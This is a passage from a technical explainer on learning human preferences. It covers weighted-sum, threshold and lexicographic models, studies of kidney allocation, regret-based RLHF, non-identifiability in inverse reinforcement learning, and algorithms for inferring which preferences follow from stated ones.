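- **Codomain span.** For every option and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another option that would produce that probability. This is a technical condition. Combined with complementarity and weak transitivity, it implies that every option has one score and that the chance of choosing it rises smoothly with its lead.
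- **Noninteractive compositionality.** Suppose a patient's number of dependents changes, or his drinking does. If we know how the person compares the original patient with each changed version, we can work out how she compares him with a version that has both changes. This makes the score a sum of separate functions, one per feature, as in an additive value function.
- **Conditionally interactive compositionality.** The same holds as long as neither change affects certain context features. This weaker condition replaces the previous one and lets the context alter the functions for the other features, so that dependents can matter for young patients and not for old ones.

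Further assumptions give special cases. If every function is a straight line and the probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry curve, the result is logistic regression, a standard way to fit a weighted sum to choices. If the functions only have to never reverse direction, they can include steps and flat stretches. Cousins et al. fit this second kind. They learn a value for each level of each feature, so a threshold can come from the data instead of being specified beforehand.

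The axioms are milder than those of classical choice theory, but they still exclude some of the rules people use. The first three give every option a single score, which rules out preference cycles. They also require that the person is never completely sure of an answer, because the proof shows that weak transitivity would otherwise fail. Cousins and his co-authors acknowledge that the axioms describe an ideal and that real decisions sometimes depart from it.

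### The kidney test

They tested the model on choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. In one study, 15 participants saw each patient's number of dependents, decades of life gained, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. In another, 40 participants saw information on each patient's elderly dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant and obesity. Removing repeated questions and failed sessions left an average of about 383 answers per person in the first study and 330 in the second.

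They added five simulated decision-makers, with 1,000 comparisons each:

- One gives a point for more years of life gained, a point for having any dependents and a point for waiting more than six years, then adds random noise.
- One favours a patient with dependents over a patient without, and uses years of life gained and then waiting time to break ties.
- One adds points for dependents, for a long wait and for years of life gained, with diminishing returns on those years.
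- One puts years of life gained first, again with diminishing returns, followed by dependents and waiting time.
- One simply counts the features that favour each patient.

For every person, real or simulated, they fitted each model to 70 percent of the answers and tested it on the other 30 percent, repeating this with 20 random splits. They trained their own model in two ways. Cross-entropy loss is the −log *P* charge described above, while hinge loss penalises only answers that the model gets wrong or barely right. These are the average shares of correct predictions for their model and some of its rivals:

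| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | .90 | .89 | .85 |
| Decision tree | .83 | .79 | .82 |
| Neural network | .89 | .86 | .87 |
| Two-stage, cross-entropy loss | .90 | .90 | .89 |
| Two-stage, hinge loss | .90 | .89 | .89 |

The researchers also report results of .90, .78 and .77 for a model they call Bradley-Terry. These weak results aren't evidence against the Bradley-Terry formula, because the model uses a neural network to compute the scores. Their logistic regression is also a Bradley-Terry model, since it works on differences between the patients' features.

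For real people, the two-stage model beat logistic regression by at most one percentage point, while accuracy varied from person to person with a standard deviation of about five or six points. These accuracies alone are not evidence that the participants used thresholds rather than plain weights. The advantage was larger, four points, for the five simulated decision-makers. Logistic regression still predicted 85 percent of their answers, even though none of them uses a plain weighted sum.

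The two-stage model was more accurate than logistic regression and the neural network for four of the five simulated decision-makers. The exception was the one who counts features. Counting can produce cyclic preferences, which the model's axioms exclude, so this is roughly where one would expect the model to lose its advantage.

The case for the two-stage model rests more on what it shows about individuals. One participant, P4, cared most about dependents and drinking and hardly at all about past crimes. According to the two-stage fit, going from no dependents to one mattered much more to P4 than going from one to two, almost as if P4 were applying a threshold. Decades of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression showed which features were important but missed the threshold and the interaction between dependents and life gained.

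Its accuracy for P4 was nevertheless .76, compared with .78 for the two-stage model (the hinge-loss version) and .70 for a decision tree. The .02 gap between it and the two-stage model is smaller than the .05 by which the two-stage model's accuracy varied across random splits. The threshold is a plausible reading of P4's answers, especially since people describe exactly this rule in interviews, but the accuracy figures can't confirm it. The study also never showed anyone a patient with more than two dependents, and with only three levels, a threshold at one looks much like a curve that flattens out.

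### Why accurate predictions don't settle the form

Suppose the car buyer has a safety threshold of 5, but the assistant uses the weighted sum with 0.75 on safety. If we draw pairs at random from all cars with whole-number scores from 0 to 10, and leave out ties, the assistant predicts her choice correctly 86 percent of the time. If she is a safety-first buyer instead, it is right 95 percent of the time. A designer who saw either figure in a test would probably be satisfied.

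The forms agree so often because most random pairs are easy. One car may be better on both criteria, or far enough ahead on safety that almost any rule favours it. About 95 percent of the assistant's mistakes with the threshold buyer involve two cars on the same side of her threshold, where one is safer and the other saves more. The fitted model can score even higher if test questions rarely include such pairs.

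Johnson and Meyer (1984) encountered this problem in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, which studied people choosing apartments. They fitted a model in which good features make up for bad ones and varied the number of apartments on offer, which changes how people process the information. The estimated parameters shifted as they had predicted, but the data did not support their prediction that accuracy would drop.

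A better check is whether the mistakes cluster on one kind of question. Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, object that ranking models by how many choices they match treats every mismatch as random error. A person's slips should be scattered over all kinds of questions, whereas a model with the wrong form repeats its mistake on one kind. The assistant's 14 percent error rate would look like ordinary carelessness by itself, but nearly all the errors came from pairs on one side of the threshold, which suggests that the form is wrong.

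Two models of the same form can also fit the data almost equally well and make different predictions elsewhere. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example with three options. In the data, people choose *a* over *c* 99 percent of the time and *c* over *b* 2 percent of the time. One Bradley-Terry model predicts 99.99 percent for the first pair and another predicts 98.01 percent, while both predict exactly 2 percent for the second. Nobody has compared *a* with *b*, and for that pair the first model gives *a* a chance above 95 percent and the second gives it an even chance. The predictions differ this much because the curve that turns score differences into probabilities is nearly flat close to certainty, so *a* scores 3.9 points more than *c* at 98.01 percent and 9.2 points more at 99.99 percent.

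*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that a reward model's high accuracy on comparisons like those in its training data doesn't guarantee that a language model trained on its scores will behave well.

### Questions that tell the forms apart

To distinguish the forms, a designer has to ask about pairs on which they disagree. For the car buyer, two questions do nearly all the work. One is G (10,5) or H (6,6). The other is M (8,0) or N (7,10), which sets one point of safety against the whole range of savings. If her answers are free of errors and her rule is one of the three from the start, the possible results are:

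- She picks H. Only the threshold rule fits.
- She picks G and N. Only a weighted sum fits, with between 50 and about 91 percent of the weight on safety.
- She picks G and M. She either puts safety first or uses a weighted sum steep enough to give the same ranking, so no further question about whole-number cars can separate the two, and the assistant doesn't need to.

P4's suspected rules would need different questions. To test for the threshold, a researcher could pose a choice between two patients, one of whom has one more dependent but also a fixed drawback, such as two more drinks a day. The other patient would have no dependents in the first question and one in the second. A weighted sum gives the same probability of choosing the patient with more dependents both times, while a threshold makes the extra dependent count only the first time. To test for the interaction, the researcher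 could compare patients who differ only in decades of life gained, once when neither has dependents and once when both have two. An additive value function again gives the same probability both times. With real people, each question would need several variants, since one surprising answer could be a slip.

A system that selects its own questions may never ask these questions. When Hatgis-Kessell and her co-authors assume error-free answers, they look for the pair on which the remaining sets of weights disagree most, and they give a pair no value if all the sets agree on it. If no weight can be negative, their procedure would rate the question about G and H as uninformative, although it is the one that could reveal the car buyer's threshold.

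## What happens when the fitted model has the wrong form

Suppose the assistant does ask about G and H. It asks the buyer to choose between A (6,4) and B (4,6) as often as between G (10,5) and H (6,6), many times each. She always follows the threshold rule, with a threshold of 5, so she picks A and H every time.

The assistant fits a weighted sum with the Bradley-Terry formula and puts a share *w* of the weight on safety. A scores higher than its alternative only if *w* is above 0.5, and H only if *w* is below 0.2. The maximum likelihood estimate of *w* is about 0.26, where A has a 28 percent chance of being chosen and H a 42 percent chance, so the best-fitting weighted sum predicts the wrong choice in both pairs.

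More answers reduce the error from having a small sample, but not the error from fitting the wrong form. The best *w* is 0.26 after 20 answers and still 0.26 after 20,000, but the designers feel more sure of it because the usual standard error falls from about 0.10 to about 0.003.

Changing the mix of questions does change the estimate, even though the buyer's preferences stay the same. If three quarters of the questions are about A and B, the best *w* rises to 0.63. The assistant then concludes that a point of safety is worth 1.7 points of savings, whereas with the even mix it concludes that a point of savings is worth nearly three points of safety.

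The designers could also let the weights add up to any total, as long as neither is negative. Both weights are then zero in the best fit to the even mix, so the assistant treats a perfectly consistent buyer as someone who chooses at random.

Anyone who compares the model's predictions with her answers will notice this failure, because a model that gives a 28 percent chance to something she always does fits badly. A model with the wrong form can also fit every answer perfectly, which is more dangerous because her answers then don't reveal the error. Keeping every model in the family that fits her answers, instead of just one, doesn't protect against this if the family leaves out her actual rule.

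### Choosing the questions well

If the mix of questions matters so much, a learner might do better with active learning, which means choosing each question based on the earlier answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this on simulated people whose rule the learner had got wrong.

Each simulated person valued options by running down a shallow decision tree, a short series of if-then questions. Such a person might value a patient more if he is over 50 and not care how far over. The researchers chose the features and cut-offs at random. The learner assumed a weighted sum and asked at most 50 comparisons. It chose them in one of three ways:

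- at random;
- by looking for the pair that its current weights put closest to a tie;
- by a Bayesian method, which looks for the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most.

The researchers then checked its predictions on 1,000 new comparisons and averaged over 50 simulated people.

When the simulated people used weighted sums, both active methods beat random questions in every set-up. When they used decision trees, most of that advantage disappeared. The active methods did about as well as random questions or worse when there were few features, and the Bayesian method was marginally ahead after 30 comparisons when there were many. Keswani and colleagues say that active learning at best converges to the best weighted sum, which still makes a fair number of mistakes.

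The likely reason, as with G and H, is that the questions that would determine the weights may not be near the person's cut-off. All three methods also did worse when features ran from 1 to 10 than when they were yes-or-no, which makes sense because a threshold on a yes-or-no feature is just a weight.

Random errors in judgment did much less harm. When the simulated people used weighted sums but misjudged the totals, the Bayesian method still did better than random questions, even with a lot of noise. Both active methods could also still do better than random questions when the form was only mildly wrong, as when the person's rule was a weighted sum plus a small number of interactions relative to the number of features.

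These are simulations, and randomly grown trees may not resemble anyone's actual rule. Ties also account for some of the poor accuracy. With four features, the trees have at most two levels, so they give at most four different values, and at least a quarter of random pairs must tie. The paper's definition of a response counts a tie as a choice of the second option, which no weighted sum can learn. The comparison between active and random questions is still informative, because the same ties affected both.

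### Adding up rewards or judging shortfalls

Some systems ask people to compare stretches of behaviour, such as two short clips of a robot at work. Their designers have to assume how people judge a clip, and nearly all have assumed that people add up the reward earned at each step and that the chance of preferring one clip follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with these sums as scores.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

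regret = *V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + *V*(end)]

where *V* is the total reward that the best behaviour would earn from a given position onward.

In a simple example, a player starts five steps from a goal and loses one point with every step until reaching it. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual assumption predicts that people will choose the two clips equally often. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If regrets replace sums in the formula, it predicts that 98 percent of choices will go to the first clip, which most people would surely choose.

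To test this, the researchers built a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and each step loses an amount that depends on the road. They taught these values to people recruited online, then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They dropped people who failed a comprehension test or preferred to hit the sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

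On answers held out from the fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. Translated back, these losses are what a model would get by giving people's actual answers a probability of about 57, 54 and 50 percent. So regret wins, but by a modest margin, and neither model predicts people very well. (Some of the answers were "no preference", and no model can get its loss on those below 0.69.)

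Stronger evidence comes from pairs whose summed rewards differed by exactly one point or exactly two. In both groups, people still leaned towards the clip that left the van better placed than it had been at the start, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. Summed reward alone cannot explain this preference.

A model with the wrong form does harm only if its errors change which behaviour comes out best. To test whether the worse model did harm, the researchers split the answers into batches, learned rewards from each batch and computed the best driving under those rewards. With batches of about 90 answers or fewer, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, so more data made up for the wrong form in practice, although the regret model's driving was nearly always a little better.

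The summed-reward model did worse than driving at random without a second set of comparisons, which the researchers had collected purely to improve it.

Summed reward also has a problem that more data can't fix, even if people do judge clips that way. Suppose each step before reaching a goal carries a penalty of one point. Adding two points to the reward for every step turns that penalty into a gain of one point, so the best plan becomes never to reach the goal. But the change raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so nobody's answers change. Knox and colleagues needed a workaround for this in their own experiments. They prove that unlimited comparisons do identify the best behaviour if people judge by regret.

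The evidence comes from one game in which the players learned their values from the instructions, so it concerns how people compare clips and not what they care about. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good play, which is doubtful in a difficult task.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people and rewording the question can bring their answers closer to a model chosen in advance. This makes the answers easier to interpret, but they may then reflect the training as much as the person. *SP3O* (2026) accepts the criticism of summed reward and proposes a model between summed reward and regret. It accounts for how good the clip's last position and action are, but assumes less knowledge of how the environment works than regret does.

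The choice of preference model may matter little for chatbots. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* points out that summed reward and regret give identical predictions when two clips share a starting point, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt usually meet these conditions. The choice matters more when people compare segments that stop before the end of a longer task, as they might with a robot or an AI agent.

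### A perfect fit that is nearly the worst choice

The clips in the van game at least contained what people cared about. But Flanigan and Si describe priorities that concern a whole decision rule, and these may not show up when people answer questions about one case at a time.

In their example, a system has two equally useful goods to hand out on two occasions, and each goes either to a member of the person's family or to a stranger. Call the family member her brother. She has two priorities. Equality has weight 1 − *e* and family has weight *e*, where *e* is less than one half, so equality matters more to her. These are the values of the possible rules:

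| Rule | Equality | Family | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good each, in either order | 1 | 1/2 | 1 − *e*/2 |
| Both to her brother | 0 | 1 | *e* |
| Both to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner asks her separately who should get each good, without showing her this table. Equality favours whichever person is not getting the other good, so it doesn't settle either question by itself. Flanigan and Si assume that she gives equal weight to every possible way of allocating the other good, so the effects of equality in favour of her brother and in favour of the stranger cancel exactly. Family favours her brother in both questions, so it alone determines which way her answers lean.

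The learner concludes that she cares only about family and gives both goods to her brother. The value she loses, compared with the best rule, is

(1 − *e*/2) − *e* = 1 − 3*e*/2

The worst possible rule, which gives both goods to the stranger, loses 1 − *e*/2. (The paper's main text has 1 − *e*, but its appendix derives 1 − *e*/2, which agrees with the table.) With *e* = 0.1, the learned rule loses 0.85 out of a possible 0.95. The more she cares about equality, the closer the learned rule's loss comes to the maximum.

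One might expect her mild interest in family to give the game away. It does make her answers less consistent. Her chance of naming her brother is

1 / (1 + exp(−*βe*/2))

where *β* is again her reliability. If *β* is 10 and *e* is 0.1, the chance is 62 percent. But it is also 62 percent for somebody with *β* = 1 and *e* = 1, who cares about nothing except family and answers carelessly. The learner doesn't know *β* in advance, so it can't tell these two people apart, however many times it asks. Telling it that equality might matter doesn't help either, because every weight on equality short of 1 fits equally well.

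Equal treatment can disappear in the same way. Suppose patients A and B differ only in their social group, and each competes with patient C for an organ in a separate case. Equal treatment requires the system to choose both A and B or neither. A person who values equal treatment and is asked about A's case has a reason to choose A if the system would choose B, and an equally strong reason not to if it wouldn't.

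Other priorities affect the person's answers in ways that the learner misreads. Suppose she wants two goods split 55 to 45 in her brother's favour over a stranger. The goods can't be divided, so the best she can do is one each. If the stranger is getting the other good, giving this one to her brother is better by 0.6 on Flanigan and Si's scale. If her brother is getting the other good, giving this one to the stranger is better by 0.4. On balance, she leans towards her brother for each good. The learner fits those answers perfectly with the rule "give it to her brother", so it gives him both goods even though she favours him only slightly.

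Some whole-rule priorities are easier to detect because they produce circular answers, or gaps between scores that no case-by-case model can reproduce. Case-by-case models fit these answers badly even with unlimited data, and the poor fit gives the designers a problem to investigate.

The exact cancellation depends on the assumption about how she answers. A real person might remember that she has just given her brother the first good and choose the stranger for the second. Her answers would then depend on the order of the questions, and a learner that tested for this could detect it. The example is also symmetrical, with two equal goods and two equally likely occasions. The proofs don't establish how often people have such priorities and answer as the theory assumes, which is an empirical question.

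Asking about rules instead of cases would solve the problem in this example, because the person would readily choose "one each" over "both to my brother". But with 20 such cases there are more than a million rules, so the designers can't ask her to compare them all. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly, then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons. For a language model, the equivalent might be to ask people whether it should treat supporters of two parties alike, since they can't express that preference by picking the better of two answers to one supporter.

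### Inferring values from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what someone values from her behaviour rather than from her answers to questions. It requires an assumption about how values produce behaviour, and designers usually assume that she acts optimally, or optimally apart from random noise. Because results about this method concern observed actions, they apply only partly to stated preferences.

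Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that small errors in the assumed form of the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred values. They measure the error in the inferred values on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred reward ranks all possible ways of behaving as the person's true reward does, and 1 means that it ranks them in the opposite order.

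The first result covers any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with values, including the standard noisy ones. A traveller who slightly prefers trains to planes might take the train 50.1 percent of the time, and one who slightly prefers planes might take it 49.9 percent of the time. They behave almost identically despite having opposite preferences, so a tiny mistake about how values turn into behaviour is enough to confuse one with the other. The theorem doesn't require everyone to have weak preferences, because a reward can also contain large terms that cancel out and don't affect behaviour.

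Such terms explain the second result, which concerns the discount factor, a measure of how much less a person values later rewards. At a factor of 0.99 per day, 100 points tomorrow are worth 99 today. A learner that assumes 0.99 can therefore attach a loss of 99 today and a gain of 100 tomorrow to any action and still explain her behaviour equally well. If her actual factor is 0.98, each pair is worth −1 to her, and a thousand of them would outweigh most of what she cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that however close the assumed factor is to the true one, the learner can't guarantee an error below 0.5. The same holds when the learner is wrong about the results of the person's actions.

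Misjudging the amount of noise in a person's stated preferences is harmless in the standard noisy models, because it rescales the inferred reward without changing the ranking of options.

These theorems describe worst cases, so they rule out a guarantee without showing that a typical learner goes badly wrong. A learner that favoured simple rewards would be unlikely to add a thousand cancelling pairs. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results, but the designers would have to be sure that the restricted set still included the true reward. Direct questions avoid part of the difficulty, since a designer who asks whether someone prefers trains or planes can understand the answer without knowing that person's discount factor.

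The assumed link between values and behaviour also determines what there is to learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. They compare two assumptions about her:

- Her average shortfall from always making the best choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then learn which choice is best for her, essentially by copying her latest one. No method can be sure of recovering how much she values the other choices.
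- Her estimates of what she likes become accurate, but she goes on choosing with the noise of the exponential formula. How often she makes each choice then reveals how much she values it, provided that the observer knows *β* and fixes the total of the values.

Suppose she settles into watching thrillers 70 percent of the time and comedies 30 percent. Under the first assumption, she must like them equally, since otherwise she would keep losing out by watching comedies. Under the second, with *β* = 1, she values thrillers 0.85 points more. Her viewing record fits both conclusions, and more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

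### Separating values from the way a person acts on them

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person values and how she acts on it. The car buyer who picks A may value safety and choose well. She may equally dislike safety and always pick the wrong car by her own values. Or she may value nothing and follow a rule that outputs A. Each explanation combines a set of values with a way of acting on them, and each can reproduce everything she will ever do.

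Armstrong and Mindermann showed, as Skalse and Abate summarise it, that preferring the simplest joint explanation of a person's values and how she acts on them doesn't make the two learnable. The reason is that "she values the opposite and always fails" takes only a few more words than the sensible explanation, and "she values nothing and does what she does" may be the shortest of all.

Armstrong's essay *Figuring out what Alice wants* gives a less outlandish example. Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and expect to lose, which would please him. More observation should settle which it is, for instance by showing how she responds when he flirts or what she tells her closest friends.

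Armstrong agrees that we could tell from behaviour whether someone wants Bob or wants money, but only by relying on many assumptions about how people in love and people in need of money behave. Without those assumptions, an agent could want Bob and still act in every situation like one that wants money. Armstrong's reply to his own theorem is that such an agent wouldn't be much like a human being. People interpret one another using assumptions that are largely the same from person to person. For example, they usually agree about who is angry and that drink impairs judgement. A system could adopt those assumptions, so he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

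Commenters on Armstrong's essay questioned whether a system should rely on the assumptions people make about each other. If people misjudge each other, a system that copies their assumptions will copy the misjudgements. The assumptions must also be inferred, which looks no easier than inferring values. Armstrong conceded that it's no easier but doesn't consider it insoluble. His theorem applies to behaviour seen from outside, and two minds that behave alike may differ internally in which outcomes they label as better or worse. Somebody would still have to decide which of those labels count as the person's values, and one commenter doubted that neuroscience could supply the measurements within ten years.

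The reply seems right but limited. Shared assumptions about people rule out the buyer who always fails and the buyer who values nothing. They help much less in telling whether a buyer uses a weighted sum or a safety threshold, because an ordinary person could use either.

Stating a preference is also behaviour, so the same argument applies to it. When someone says "I prefer A" or presses a button to choose it, treating her answer as evidence that A is better by her own standards already relies on one of the shared assumptions. That assumption is reasonable when she is choosing a car. It is weaker when she has never thought about the question before, or when she is judging how a system should treat thousands of people but sees only two of them.

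## Inferring only what every consistent model agrees on

Even if the car buyer meant exactly what she said about A (6,4) and B (4,6), many preference models fit her answer. In preference inference, a conclusion follows only if all of these models imply it.

Wilson and colleagues define implication relative to a family *M* of preference models. Let Γ be the set of preferences the person has stated, and let φ be a new statement, such as "G is better than H". Then Γ implies φ if every model in *M* that satisfies all of Γ also satisfies φ.

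A computer can't apply this definition directly, because even the weighted sums of two criteria include one model for every weight between 0 and 1. But it can look for a counterexample, meaning a model that agrees with everything the person said and disagrees with φ. Write ¬φ for the opposite of φ. The opposite of "G is better than H" is "H is at least as good as G", and a model that ranks all the options, with ties allowed, satisfies exactly one of the two. So Γ implies φ exactly when no model in *M* satisfies Γ and ¬φ together:

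- If every model that satisfies Γ satisfies φ, none of them satisfies ¬φ, so no model satisfies Γ and ¬φ together.
- If no model satisfies Γ and ¬φ together, every model that satisfies Γ fails ¬φ and therefore satisfies φ.

Designers therefore need only a test of whether a set of statements is consistent. To compare G and H, they run it twice. If her answers are inconsistent with "H is at least as good as G", then G is better. If they are inconsistent with "G is at least as good as H", then H is better. If both tests find a model that fits, the comparison remains undecided.

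A new answer can only remove models, so it never overturns an earlier conclusion, whereas any new answer can reverse the recommendation from a fitted model. But if the answers contradict each other, no model fits them all and every statement follows trivially, so a system has to deal with contradictions before drawing conclusions.

### Finding the weights that fit

For weighted sums, the consistency test is a linear programme, a problem in which software maximises a quantity subject to linear inequalities. Corrente and colleagues give such programmes for several forms of value function. To test whether G is better than H, the computer looks for the weights *w*ᵢ that make a margin *ε* as large as possible, subject to these constraints:

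- no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1;
- *U*(*a*) ≥ *U*(*b*) + *ε* whenever the person has said that *a* is better than *b*;
- *U*(H) ≥ *U*(G), which is the opposite of the statement under test.

The margin is needed because linear programmes can't handle "strictly greater than". If the largest possible *ε* is above zero, some weights agree with all her answers without putting G ahead of H. If it is zero or less, or if no weights meet the constraints, there is no counterexample, so G is better.

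With two criteria we can do this by hand. Let *w* be the weight on safety and 1 − *w* the weight on savings. The buyer's answer that A is better than B means

6*w* + 4(1 − *w*) > 4*w* + 6(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to *w* > 1/2. For G (10,5) to be better than H (6,6), we need

10*w* + 5(1 − *w*) > 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to *w* > 1/5. Every weight above 1/2 is also above 1/5, so G is better than H in every consistent model. The same calculation works for the other pairs.

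| Statement | Weight on safety that it needs | Does it follow from her answer? |
|---|---|---|
| E (8,5) is better than F (3,6) | More than 1/6 | Yes |
| G (10,5) is better than H (6,6) | More than 1/5 | Yes |
| C (7,2) is better than D (6,9) | More than 7/8 | No |
| D (6,9) is better than C (7,2) | Less than 7/8 | No |

The linear programme gives the same results. When it tests G against H, the third constraint limits *w* to at most 1/5, so A's best margin over B is −1.2 points. When it tests C against D, *w* can be as high as 7/8, where A leads B by 1.5 points, so a counterexample exists.

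The fitted model with a weight of 0.75 recommended D. Preference inference recommends neither C nor D, since a weight of 0.9 fits her answer just as well and puts C ahead.

One answer can still settle many comparisons. Among cars with whole-number scores from 0 to 10, there are 3,025 pairs that dominance can't settle because one car is safer and the other saves more. The buyer's answer about A and B settles 1,705 of them, those where the gap in safety is at least as large as the gap in savings, and leaves 1,320 open. How much the next answer helps depends on which car she prefers. If she prefers C to D, the weight on safety must be above 7/8, and only 60 pairs stay open. If she prefers D, the weight is between 1/2 and 7/8, and 1,220 pairs stay open.

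The scores themselves may be uncertain. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (Corrente, Greco and Słowiński, 2012) allows for scores known only as a range, and the strictest comparison it defines sets one option's worst possible scores against the other's best. Suppose G's safety score is somewhere between 7 and 10. At 7, G is one point ahead of H on safety and one point behind on savings, so every safety weight above 1/2 still favours G. If the score could be as low as 6.5, G would need a safety weight above 2/3, and the conclusion would no longer follow.

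### Finding an order of importance

A lexicographic model has no weights to find. The unknown is the order of the criteria, and 20 criteria have more than two quintillion possible orders. Wilson and his colleagues avoid trying them all. They say that a criterion supports a stated preference if the preferred option scores better on it, and opposes the preference if that option scores worse. An order satisfies a strict preference if a criterion that supports it comes before every criterion that opposes it. This leads to a greedy algorithm, which builds the order one criterion at a time and never goes back:

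1. Start with an empty order.
2. Look for an unused criterion that opposes no stated preference, except for preferences that a criterion already in the order supports. Add it to the end.
3. Repeat until no criterion qualifies.
4. If the criteria in the order support every strict preference, the stated preferences are consistent and the order satisfies them. Otherwise, no order does.

*Towards Fast Algorithms for the Preference Consistency Problem Based on Hierarchical Models* (George, Wilson and O'Sullivan, 2024) illustrates this with three desserts. The scores are percentages of the recommended daily intake, so lower is better.

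| | Calories | Sugar | Fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple pie | 10 | 23 | 20 |
| Chocolate cake | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| Ice cream | 11 | 16 | 24 |

The person says that ice cream is better than apple pie and that chocolate cake is at least as good as apple pie. Calories and fat both favor apple pie over ice cream, so neither can go first. Sugar favors ice cream over apple pie and is equal for the cake and the pie, so the algorithm puts sugar first. Fat can go second because sugar already ranks ice cream above apple pie. Calories go last, and the resulting order of sugar, fat, calories satisfies both statements.

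She hasn't compared ice cream with chocolate cake. To find out whether ice cream must be better, the algorithm adds the opposite statement, that the cake is at least as good as the ice cream, and runs again. Sugar opposes the new statement, and calories and fat still oppose the preference for ice cream over pie. No criterion can go first, so the algorithm stops with an empty order, which leaves her strict preference without support. The three statements are therefore inconsistent, so ice cream must be better than chocolate cake.

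The algorithm never has to backtrack, because adding a criterion can only give more preferences support. A criterion that qualifies now will still qualify later, so it doesn't matter which one is added first. If the algorithm stops while a strict preference still lacks support, no order of the criteria fits all the preferences. Every leftover criterion then opposes some unsupported preference whose two options tie on all the criteria already in the order. In any other order that used leftover criteria, the first of them to appear would contradict one of those preferences. An order that used none of them would leave the unsupported strict preference as a tie.

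A careful implementation takes time proportional to the number of criteria times the number of stated preferences. With 20 criteria and 100 preferences, that is about 2,000 elementary steps.

The desserts example assumes that less sugar is better for everyone. But a system may not know which airline a traveller likes, or whether she would rather fly by day or by night. Wilson (2014), in *Preference Inference Based on Lexicographic Models*, shows how to infer preferences efficiently in such cases, including from general rules such as "a hotel with a pool is at least as good as the same hotel without one". Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, extend the method to a mixture of strict and weak statements. In an example of theirs, a traveller makes two statements:

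- A daytime economy flight with KLM is better than a night-time business flight with KLM.
- The night-time business flight with KLM is at least as good as a daytime economy flight with LAN.

Time of day can't be her most important criterion, because her first statement would then mean that she prefers day to night, and her second would be false. The same argument rules out class. So she puts the airline first and prefers KLM. The airline makes no difference between two LAN flights, so her first statement implies that she prefers daytime economy to night-time business on LAN too. The system can therefore rank two LAN flights that she never compared, even though she told it nothing directly about any single criterion.

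### When two criteria may be equally important

The greedy algorithm relies on a strict order, so it doesn't cover Wilson and colleagues' models in which criteria can share a level and have their scores added. Their own example has three options and three criteria. With the scores reversed so that higher is better again, it looks like this:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
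| X | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the person says that X is better than Y. If she ranks the criteria strictly, criterion 1 must come first, because it is the only one on which X beats Y. That gives the ranking X, Z, Y, which determines her preference between every pair.

If criteria can share a level, her top level may be criterion 1 alone or criteria 1 and 3 together. The combined scores for criteria 1 and 3 are 3 for X, 2 for Y and 3 for Z. Z is better than Y in both cases, so that conclusion still follows. But X and Z tie if criteria 1 and 3 share the top level, and criterion 2 can't separate them because both score 0 on it, so we can conclude only that X is at least as good as Z.

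The conclusions are weaker still if she said only that X is at least as good as Y. She might then also put criteria 1 and 2 together at her top level, which gives X and Y two points each and Z one point, and ignore criterion 3. Y is better than Z in that model, but Z is better than Y if she uses criterion 1 alone. We therefore can't infer how she ranks Y and Z, though we can still infer that X is at least as good as Z.

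The greedy algorithm fails here because criteria 1 and 2 each separate X from Y alone but cancel out together. An algorithm therefore has to consider combinations, and ten criteria can form 1,023 groups and more than 100 million hierarchies. Choosing one group early may also use up a criterion needed for a later group.

Wilson and colleagues prove that preference inference takes polynomial time (the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem) if the person ranks the criteria strictly. They also prove that it is coNP-complete once two criteria may share a level, even if the person states only weak preferences. An algorithm that was fast in every such case would also make many other problems fast to solve, such as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

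The proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of stated preferences. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and requirements such as "the second is true, or the fifth is false, or the sixth is true". Each variable gets two criteria, one for "true" and one for "false". The stated preferences force any counterexample to the query to use exactly one criterion from each pair, and at least one of the three criteria that would meet each requirement. The query therefore has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

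Showing that a conclusion follows from the stated preferences is hard, because it means ruling out every hierarchy that fits those preferences but contradicts the conclusion. Confirming that a conclusion does not follow is easy, because one such hierarchy is enough.

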